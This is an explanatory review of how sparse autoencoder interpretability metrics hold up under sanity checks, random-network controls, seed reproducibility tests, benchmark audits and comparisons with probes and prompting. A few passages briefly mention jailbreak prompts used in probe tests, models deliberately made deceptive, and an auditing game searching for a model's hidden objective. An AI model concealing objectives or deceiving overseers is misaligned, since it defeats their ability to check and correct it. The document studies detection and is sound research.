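In intruder detection, Paulo and Belrose's main test, a person or a language model reads five passages and tries to find the intruder. Four of the passages activate a given latent, while the intruder activates other latents but not that one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents from SAEs on a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% on passages from the top tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third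 of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its accuracy on each latent had a rank correlation of 0.83 with that of the two human raters. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B agreed with them much less, so the choice of scorer still matters. On 40 latents that both people scored, their results had a correlation of 0.87, though from only three to five sets of passages per latent. Both raters also invented the test, so ratings from outsiders would be better evidence.

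Among the older scores, fuzzing had a correlation of 0.77 with human accuracy, about the same as the 0.75 for a language model on the intruder test in the same comparison. Detection's correlation was only 0.48. These results are therefore strong evidence that scoring without explanations matches human judgement better than detection does, but not that it matches it better than fuzzing does.

The two studies rank the scores in opposite orders. Van der Ben and colleagues found detection the most stable score and fuzzing unreliable under every change they made, but in Paulo and Belrose's test, fuzzing tracked human judgement far better than detection did. Both results could hold if the amount of testing differed. If a score's errors are independent, its correlation with another measure cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a score with an intraclass correlation of 0.35 should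 not exceed about 0.59. Fuzzing's correlation with human judgement reached 0.77 in Paulo and Belrose's test, so it must have been more repeatable there. They scored each latent on 100 prompts, which would average out much of the random variation from the choice of passages.

Intruder detection still relies on easy comparisons. Paulo and Belrose choose the intruder at random from passages that activate other latents, so it will usually be about an unrelated subject. Four passages about violins and one about tax are easy to separate, whether the latent stands for violins, string instruments or music. The test also cannot detect when a latent fails to activate on relevant text, because the other four passages are all ones on which it is known to be active. Passing shows only that those passages have something recognisable in common, so a latent that is active on one particular word would pass,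 even in a network that had never been trained.

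## Do the scores fall when the network or the features are random?

The scores usually fall, but sometimes so little that a high score doesn't show whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found anything the network learned. Researchers have tested this by training SAEs on language models with random weights and by fixing parts of the SAE at random values. Both are controls, like the random labels Hewitt and Liang used to test probes.

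### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared five versions of each model. In the table, an embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a token when it enters the network.

| Version | What is random | What an SAE could still find |
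|---|---|---|
| Trained | nothing | anything the network learned, and which token is present |
| Step 0 | all weights, as they were before training began | which token is present |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | all weights, redrawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones | which token is present |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | all weights except the trained embeddings (input and output) | which token is present, and what the embeddings encode about it |
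| Control | the embeddings, redrawn every time a token appears | nothing consistent about any token |

For each SAE, a language model explained 100 latents and scored the explanations by fuzzing, which tests whether a scorer can tell correctly marked words from wrongly marked ones. On Pythia-6.9B, the largest model tested, the scores for the trained network and the three randomised ones overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the randomised networks' activations about as well as the trained network's, and often far better than the control's. Loss recovered was not a useful measure here, because a random network predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

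The trained and random networks differed more in the smaller models. On Pythia-70M, explanation scores for the randomised versions were relatively low, and Heap and colleagues note that Anthropic researchers had found a clear gap in a one-layer model.

The networks also differed in how many different tokens activated each latent. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits if all of a latent's activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. It was lower in the randomised networks and did not rise in the same way. The control's latents had consistently high entropy but were nearly impossible to explain, so high entropy alone is not a good sign. Only the trained network had latents with both high entropy and high explanation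 scores.

Individual latents illustrate the difference. In a re-randomised network, one latent was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which share only those letters. In the trained network, a latent at layer 8 was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. But the trained network also had simple latents, including one at its first layer that was active mainly on "Security".

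### Why a random network can score well

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network preserves. Suppose z is a long list, mostly zeros, that records which properties a token has, and D is a table that gives each property a direction. The token enters the network as x = Dz. If the network multiplies x by random weights W, the result is

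Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged and only the directions are new, so an SAE can look for the same properties as before.

Real networks also contain steps that are not multiplications, such as setting negative numbers to zero. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with such steps, SAEs could reconstruct the output from few latents almost as well for pure noise as for data with a sparse structure. This supports the other explanation, that random networks create some sparse structure themselves. Heap and colleagues do not establish which effect is larger in language models.

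A high score on a random network does not make the same score on a trained network meaningless. The random network does carry information about which token it received, so the "Stark" latent is a correct finding about that network, and a good explanation of it should score high. But a high average is not evidence that the SAE found something the network learned. An SAE on a trained network could have many latents for abstract subjects and still have the same average score as an SAE on a random network that has none.

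Heap and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, calling the common SAE metrics "useful but insufficient proxies". They write that their result "does not imply" that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features from trained models, and they recommend routine comparisons with randomised networks. They tested one family of models and mostly used a single model as both explainer and scorer, so the metrics might separate trained from random networks better in other set-ups.

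### Artificial data with 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations with known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined an average of 20 features from a set of 3,200, where each feature was a random direction. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. To see which features an SAE had recovered, the researchers found the latent closest to each feature by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

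When every feature was equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which gives each latent its own learned activation threshold) and Matryoshka, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. The features were recoverable, since TopK succeeded on the same data.

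Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in language models. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones. Much of this is due to the frequencies the researchers chose. The most common 9% of features make up about 59% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing nearly all the other features.

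*Sparse but Wrong* had shown that an SAE with too few active latents learns the wrong features. These results show that an SAE with the right L0 can still learn the wrong ones. However, Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, where the designs that reconstructed better mostly recovered features better too. At an L0 of 20, the designs ranked in the same order on reconstruction and recovery, with TopK first and Matryoshka last. Reconstruction can therefore rank designs correctly even when its absolute value is a poor measure of how many features they found.

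*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 SAEs trained on artificial data with 256 features. Their reconstruction error was close to the lowest possible, but they matched only 215 of 51,200 features (0.42%), counting each feature once per SAE. They also used 10 to 28 times as many active latents as the data required, so checking sparsity would have exposed the problem.

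### Freezing parts of the SAE at random values

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues built three handicapped SAEs and compared them with normal ones.

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder and the constants learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at 0.8 or more.
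- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so the SAE can learn only the thresholds at which latents become active and the decoder.

The main tests used SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B with 500 million tokens. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. Sparse probing uses one latent per concept, and guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing is the RAVEL test from SAEBench.

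| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability (the explanation score), 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Each figure is for the baseline that did best on that measure, which was the soft-frozen decoder for interpretability and causal editing and the frozen decoder for sparse probing, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure.

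The statistical tests covered two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. Trained SAEs were significantly better than the partly random baselines in 20 of 30 comparisons on causal editing, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and all 30 on variance explained. Variance explained measures reconstruction, which was the measure that had failed on the artificial data.

#### Why the baselines score well

The frozen decoder's result on sparse probing is less surprising given that sparse probing, like explanation scores, depends only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines that, and this baseline's encoder is trained. The test also picks the best latent for each concept out of tens of thousands, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some will match a concept by chance. The random directions also had an advantage, because the researchers drew them to vary in the same way as the model's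 real activations. With directions drawn uniformly at random, variance explained fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

The frozen decoder did poorly on causal editing. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, which is barely better. In the other layer of Gemma and in Llama, even trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline that matched them there was also barely better than an edit that did nothing.

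The frozen encoder is the best control for explanation scores, because it makes the activation patterns themselves random. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the average for the trained SAE was 0.90. Some probably scored so well because similar texts produce similar activations, so even a random latent with a high threshold tends to pick out texts that have something in common.

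The soft-frozen decoder did best overall, but it is also the least random of the three. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent could line up with a given feature is below 10^−300, and conclude that the SAE must be combining nearly fixed random directions. But a latent can contribute to a feature without lining up with it. A latent with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can be 0.8 times that start plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it. Its similarity to a feature could reach 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in this model.

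They also tried stricter limits. The last row below is the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions, which cannot move at all.

| Required similarity to the start | Largest learned part | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

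Causal editing got worse as the learned part of the decoder shrank, and it lost most of its advantage over doing nothing once that part was gone. This suggests that the test responds to what the decoder learns. Sparse probing scores hardly changed, so they are very weak evidence that an SAE's directions are right.

An early abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ended by suggesting that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version calls the findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The experiments support the later wording better because they compare scores and cannot show what the trained latents represent. No published rebuttal seems to have appeared by October 2026.

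### Do two training runs find the same latents?

If a latent depends mainly on its random starting values, it should not reappear in an SAE trained with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each latent reappears across 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, differing only in their seeds. They counted a latent as reappearing if another SAE had a latent whose similarity to it was at least 0.7.

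On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. In a random dictionary of this size (16,384 directions of 768 numbers each), the best match by chance would have a similarity of only about 0.14, so most of these latents must get their directions from the data. The reappearance rate also counts against the idea behind the soft-frozen baseline, that decoder directions stay close to their random starts. If two latents from different runs moved towards the same feature, but only as far as that baseline allows, their similarity would be about 0.36. But the evidence for that idea came from a different design on a different model, in the first 10% of training.

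Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of runs and stable if it reappeared in at least 95%. Switching off unstable latents barely affected reconstruction or the model's predictions, even with four times as many switched off to make up for their lower activity. Explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents, compared with 11% of stable ones.

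As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. Any two non-parallel vectors in a plane can be combined to reach every point in it, so two SAEs can represent the same plane with different pairs of latents. In such a region, there is no strong reason to treat any single latent as one of the model's own features.

Agreement between runs also depends on how long the SAE trains. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares similarity between seeds with that of random dictionaries. With limited compute, reconstruction could seem to have plateaued while similarity between seeds was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training made the decoders agree more, but agreement on when latents were active lagged behind.

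*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. Two latents were a strict match only if the similarity was above 0.7 both between their encoder directions and between their decoder directions.

| Training tokens | Strict matches, BatchTopK | Strict matches, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
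| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close to the full-data SAEs in reconstruction, and those trained on 25 million came very close. Explanation scores did not rise consistently with more data, and in several settings they were higher with less. A researcher who relied on these metrics could have stopped training when hardly any of the BatchTopK latents matched those of the larger run. In one moderately similar pair of matched ReLU latents, the automated explanation was about medical topics for the smaller run's latent and mathematical expressions for the larger run's.

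Agreement between independent runs may be lower than these figures. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random values.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) tries to make SAEs more consistent by replacing the encoder with a search for the best sparse combination of latents for each input. It reports better agreement between seeds on both language and vision models. This agreement is a useful check, but it is also a proxy metric. Training rewards absorption regardless of the seed, so two SAEs could agree perfectly on a "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short".

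## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have mostly done worse than simpler methods on practical tasks such as detecting a known concept, steering a model's answers and removing knowledge. The best method was usually a linear probe, a written instruction or fine-tuning (further training on examples). Choosing latents (the features an SAE learns) more carefully has since made SAEs better at steering. SAEs may also help people discover things they had not thought to look for, which these comparisons don't test.

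Researchers can score a practical task without knowing the model's true features, and comparing an SAE with a simpler method shows how much of the result requires the SAE. Explanation scores don't provide this check, since Heap and colleagues got similar scores from random and trained networks.

### Detecting concepts in 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued that if SAEs improve our understanding of models, they should also improve results on a real task that is hard to fake, and they chose probing. If each latent stands for one concept, a probe that uses only a few latents should be less likely to learn spurious patterns in its training data than a probe that uses all the activations.

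The researchers collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They trained ordinary probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text, using five methods that ranged from logistic regression (a linear probe) to small neural networks. For the SAE probes, they ran the same activations through a Gemma Scope SAE, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on those latents.

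The researchers compared SAE probes with simpler methods by simulating a practitioner who picks whichever method scores best on validation data and then uses it on test data. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the available methods raised the test score. If they had trained many SAE probes and reported whichever did best on the test data, luck alone could have made SAEs look better.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, so they then tested harder conditions.

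| Condition | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | between 2 and 1,024 training examples | no average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | between 5% and 95% of examples were "yes" | no average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped at random | no meaningful gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | test texts translated, altered or made harder, in 8 datasets | SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression |

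One of the shifted datasets shows how an SAE probe can fail. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not activate on the French phrase at all. Someone who had seen only English examples would have thought the latent represented living rooms in general.

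These results seem to conflict with a 2024 report from Anthropic, in which SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Anthropic had used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. However, Anthropic's baseline also took the highest value of each number in the activations across the text. This works poorly, probably because individual numbers in the activations rarely mean anything. Against a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to, the win rate fell to 8.7%.

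The study's designers acknowledge that probing is itself a proxy metric for how useful SAEs are, and that even a perfect list of a model's features might help a probe only a little. The metric is at least fairly steady, since Chanin found a version of this test to be the most reliable of the SAEBench metrics he audited.

### Detecting harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar test on a single safety-relevant task in a March 2025 post. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect when a user wants help with something harmful. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Some of the harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only how many words it had. The team tested the probes on 3,850 prompts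 from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that the probes had not seen in training.

A linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. This is much better than in *False Sense of Security*, where probes labelled most unfamiliar harmful requests harmless. The DeepMind team had removed formatting differences between its harmful and harmless training prompts, which may have helped. The metrics also differ, since a badly placed threshold lowers the accuracy reported in *False Sense of Security* but not AUROC.

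The SAE probes did worse than the linear probe. No single latent could separate even the training prompts. Probes with about 20 latents could, but their accuracy fell more than the linear probe's on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Their AUROC was lower than that of probes on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. The team could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no such single concept. The second explanation would be a weaker criticism of SAEs, but they would still be less useful for this task.

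### Steering a model's answers

Researchers steer a model by changing its activations while it generates text, so that a chosen concept appears in the answer. With an SAE, they add a multiple of one latent's decoder direction to the activations. Until 2025, most tests of steering were small and did not compare it with asking for the concept in the prompt.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two Gemma models. For each of four layers, it took 500 concepts from the automated explanations of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. The other methods got 144 training examples per concept, mostly written by a language model. The paper tested each method on detecting the concept in new text and on steering the model toward it.

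For the steering test, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept (C), followed the user's instruction (I) and was fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A rating of 0 on any of the three makes the score 0, so a method cannot do well by repeating the concept and ignoring the question.

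| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a few added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its explanation | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
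| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts only | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it to get a direction. This takes almost no training, and it beat the SAE on both tests. Prompting was far ahead on steering. An answer with no rating of 0 scores at least 1, so the SAE's average of 0.165 means that at most one answer in six met all three criteria even partly. For prompting, the scores imply that at least 45% did.

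Poor explanations probably caused much of the SAE's weakness at detection. When Wu and colleagues chose the latent using labelled examples instead of its explanation, the SAE's AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They accept that the automated explanations were part of the problem, since these often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so 0.917 is weak evidence that even a well-chosen latent adds anything.

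Better explanations of the latents might not have fixed steering. Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was also among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. A direction that detects a concept does not necessarily make the model write about it.

### Removing knowledge

To remove knowledge with an SAE, researchers find latents related to the unwanted subject and hold them at a fixed value while the model runs, which is much like steering the model away from that subject. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried this in 2024 with knowledge about bioweapons, and it worked less well than existing unlearning methods. Kantamneni and colleagues cite it as one of the few negative results on SAEs published at the time.

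Editing activations can also affect answers on other subjects, and stronger edits usually do more damage. In AxBench, stronger steering made answers follow the user's instruction less well for every method. SAEBench adopted Farrell's set-up as its unlearning test.

This approach also only suppresses the knowledge, because anyone with access to the weights could run the model without the SAE.

### What the DeepMind team decided

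In the post that reported their results on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues also announced that they would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Besides their own experiment, they cited the work of Kantamneni, Farrell and Wu, and known faults of SAEs such as absorption. They wrote that no single failure was strong evidence, because some tasks might suit SAEs badly, but that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should have been easier to find tasks on which they beat the baselines. The successes were mostly on narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns in computer code).

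The team expected SAEs to keep some uses but speculated that the field had put too much effort into them. It recommended working less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on understanding SAEs' faults. It saw Matryoshka SAEs as a hopeful sign. Its plans included comparing models with one another and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive.

Kantamneni's group took a similar position in its post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, writing that it is reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version of SAEs, but that this is different from believing current SAEs are great.

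### How better-chosen latents narrowed the gap

Most of the later progress has been in steering, where researchers found that the choice of latent matters a great deal. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether choosing latents, or whole SAEs, with high explanation scores improves steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and scored each SAE's explanations with SAEBench and its steering with AxBench.

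Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' explanation scores and their steering performance was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this is the share of SAE pairs in which the one with the higher explanation score also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. The better-explained SAE therefore steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and was close to zero or uncertain at an L0 of 160 or more.

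The weak link between explanation scores and steering makes sense, because explanation scores test when a latent is active, while steering depends on how its direction affects the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that most latents were good at one or the other and only a few at both. The paper proposed an output score, which measures how much amplifying a latent raises the probability of the tokens it promotes. When latents were filtered by this score, SAEs did best on AxBench at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at another, in a comparison that covered methods that edit activations but not prompting.

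Wang and colleagues proposed a different filter. They amplify one latent and measure the change in −ln p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. For instance, if amplifying a latent raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, −ln p falls by 0.59. Latents that cause large changes in either direction are candidates for steering. The table gives the average steering scores.

| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
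|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in −ln p | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting latents raised the scores by a factor of about two or more, but they remain far below the 0.894 that prompting reached in AxBench. Part of the gain comes from dropping the concepts of latents that steer badly, so the higher average doesn't mean that a user could steer towards any concept they chose. Wang's team also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so some of the gain could be luck.

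After this selection, the correlation between explanation and steering scores fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero, so explanation scores no longer seemed to help predict which SAEs steered well. The paper suggests that interpretability may even harm steering among the best latents, but the negative correlations in its subgroups are small and could easily be chance.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a "partial rebuttal" of AxBench, attributing the poor results of sparse autoencoders to the explanations of their latents. They replaced these explanations with users' tags from Stack Exchange posts on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. For example, they labeled a latent "baseball" if it was active on many tokens in posts with that tag and few in other posts. They also filtered by output score and kept the 50 best latent-label pairs for each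 forum.

With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering in Gemma-2-9B came close to the LoRA score from AxBench. When the researchers used 100 random latents with their original explanations, they got poor scores like those in AxBench, which suggests that selection and labelling made the difference. The output score added little. Unlike Wang's group, the researchers found no great advantage in very sparse SAEs.

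The comparison with LoRA is uneven because LoRA was scored on the AxBench concepts, while the SAE was scored on simple topics matched to the latents that fitted them best. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, so the new concepts were probably easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen report that SAEs still did worse than prompting overall. They describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research, where it can confirm that a label is right.

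*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding related latents that have split off from the highest-scoring ones can improve steering, so choosing latents by statistical score alone is not the best strategy.

### Can SAEs discover what nobody thought to look for?

In all of these comparisons, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept and a prompt needs its name, but an SAE produces its latents without either. Defenders of SAEs therefore argue that the method should do best when people don't know what they are looking for.

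While preparing its data on harmful requests, the DeepMind team found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was active on question marks. The team then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. A probe could have scored well just by detecting questions. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have caught this with linear probes alone, short of reading through the data. They removed the flaw before comparing the methods, so the SAE probably helped the linear probe that outperformed it.

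Kantamneni and colleagues had similar finds. In a dataset for telling human writing from text by ChatGPT, a latent for punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent for bad grammar disagreed with many of the labels, and the latent was often right. Three language models, voting on 1,000 of the sentences, judged 25% of the labels wrong. (An earlier check by native speakers had put the disagreement at 13%, so 25% may be too high.)

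In both cases, the researchers later found that logistic regression could expose the same flaw. For the ChatGPT data, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and saw that it responded most to punctuation. This weakens the case for SAEs, but they already knew which flaws to look for when they tried the baseline. On the mislabelled CoLA sentences, the single latent was also considerably more accurate than logistic regression, possibly because the SAE was never trained on the wrong labels.

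In a discussion below the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to the DeepMind test. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes any advantage on unfamiliar data. The test measures whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether the SAE found the right concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people keep or reject latents according to their meaning. Kantamneni's group had tried something similar, having a language model rank the latents and dropping the least relevant. This raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the shifted datasets, which was small compared with the loss from the shift.

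A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs, because it implied that SAEs had not found the right concepts. He agreed that SAEs were most useful for discovery and for generating hypotheses, but was unsure whether these should be the field's main focus. Another team member compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels, and questioned whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's activations.

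Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unexpected problems. He sees more value in cases where people know about a problem but lack the data to isolate it. His example is the experiment behind SAEBench's test of spurious correlation removal, in which he and his co-workers stopped a classifier from relying on gender without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks took this as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still believes the approach could work on harder ones. Another participant doubted that such problems would be common, since people could usually create the missing data with some effort.

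The claim that SAEs help with discovery is harder to test than claims about detection or steering, because there is no list of right answers for things nobody has noticed. One way to test it is to plant a problem in a model and see who finds it. Marks and his co-workers did this in an auditing game, where teams searched for a model's hidden objective. SAE-based techniques at first seemed to be the best tool, but Marks reports that semantic search, which looks through the training data for passages with a given meaning, was a good baseline.

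## Are the benchmarks that replaced reconstruction and sparsity reliable?

These benchmarks are only partly reliable. In May 2026, Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its scores and advised researchers to stop using two of them. The other four did better, but most of them could not reliably rank sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of similar design.

The two scores Chanin rejected are spurious correlation removal (SCR), which switches off latents to remove an unwanted concept, and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which switches off one category's latents and checks that other categories are unharmed. The other four are the automated explanation score, the RAVEL test of editing single facts, sparse probing on five datasets, and a newer version of sparse probing on 113 datasets collected by Kantamneni's group. He left out SAEBench's absorption test, which diagnoses a single fault, and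 its unlearning test, which needs chat models.

He began with five properties that any good metric should have:

- It rises with the SAE's true quality wherever researchers can compute that quality.
- It rises as the SAE trains.
- It gives the same SAE the same score whatever the random seed.
- It separates different SAEs by much more than its own jitter.
- It ranks SAEs in the same order when researchers change a setting that shouldn't matter, such as how many latents the test switches off.

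### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. Any difference between the five scores is noise in the test. From the standard deviation s of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the gap means anything:

smallest trustworthy difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

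The √2 accounts for the noise in both scores. The multiplier would be 1.96 if he knew the noise exactly, but it is 2.78 because he estimated s from only five runs. If two SAEs were equally good, a gap this large would turn up about 5% of the time.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest trustworthy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
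| Automated explanation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents off | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents off | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents off | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

With 50 latents turned off, another SAE would have to score above 0.177 or below 0.011 on TPP for a single run to distinguish it from this one. At TPP's standard setting of ten latents, the difference needed to distinguish them is larger than this SAE's score.

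Van der Ben and colleagues found the automated explanation scores of single latents almost unrepeatable. The overall score looks steady partly because SAEBench averages over 1,000 latents, which cancels most of that noise. Chanin also kept the text and the models fixed, so his figure leaves out the variation from changing them.

Researchers can lower the threshold by averaging several runs. Chanin puts it at about 1.6s for three runs per SAE and 1.0s for five, but his own formula gives about 2.3s and 1.5s. Anyone who used his rounded figures would accept some differences that are still within the noise.

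The threshold also accounts only for noise in the test. It can show that one SAE scores higher than another, but not that the first one's design is better, because another SAE of the same design trained from a different seed may score differently.

### Following SAEs through training

To see whether scores rise with training, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 50 or 100 active latents. He scored snapshots of each over 1.5 billion training tokens. Reconstruction, sparse probing, the explanation score and RAVEL's overall score improved for every SAE.

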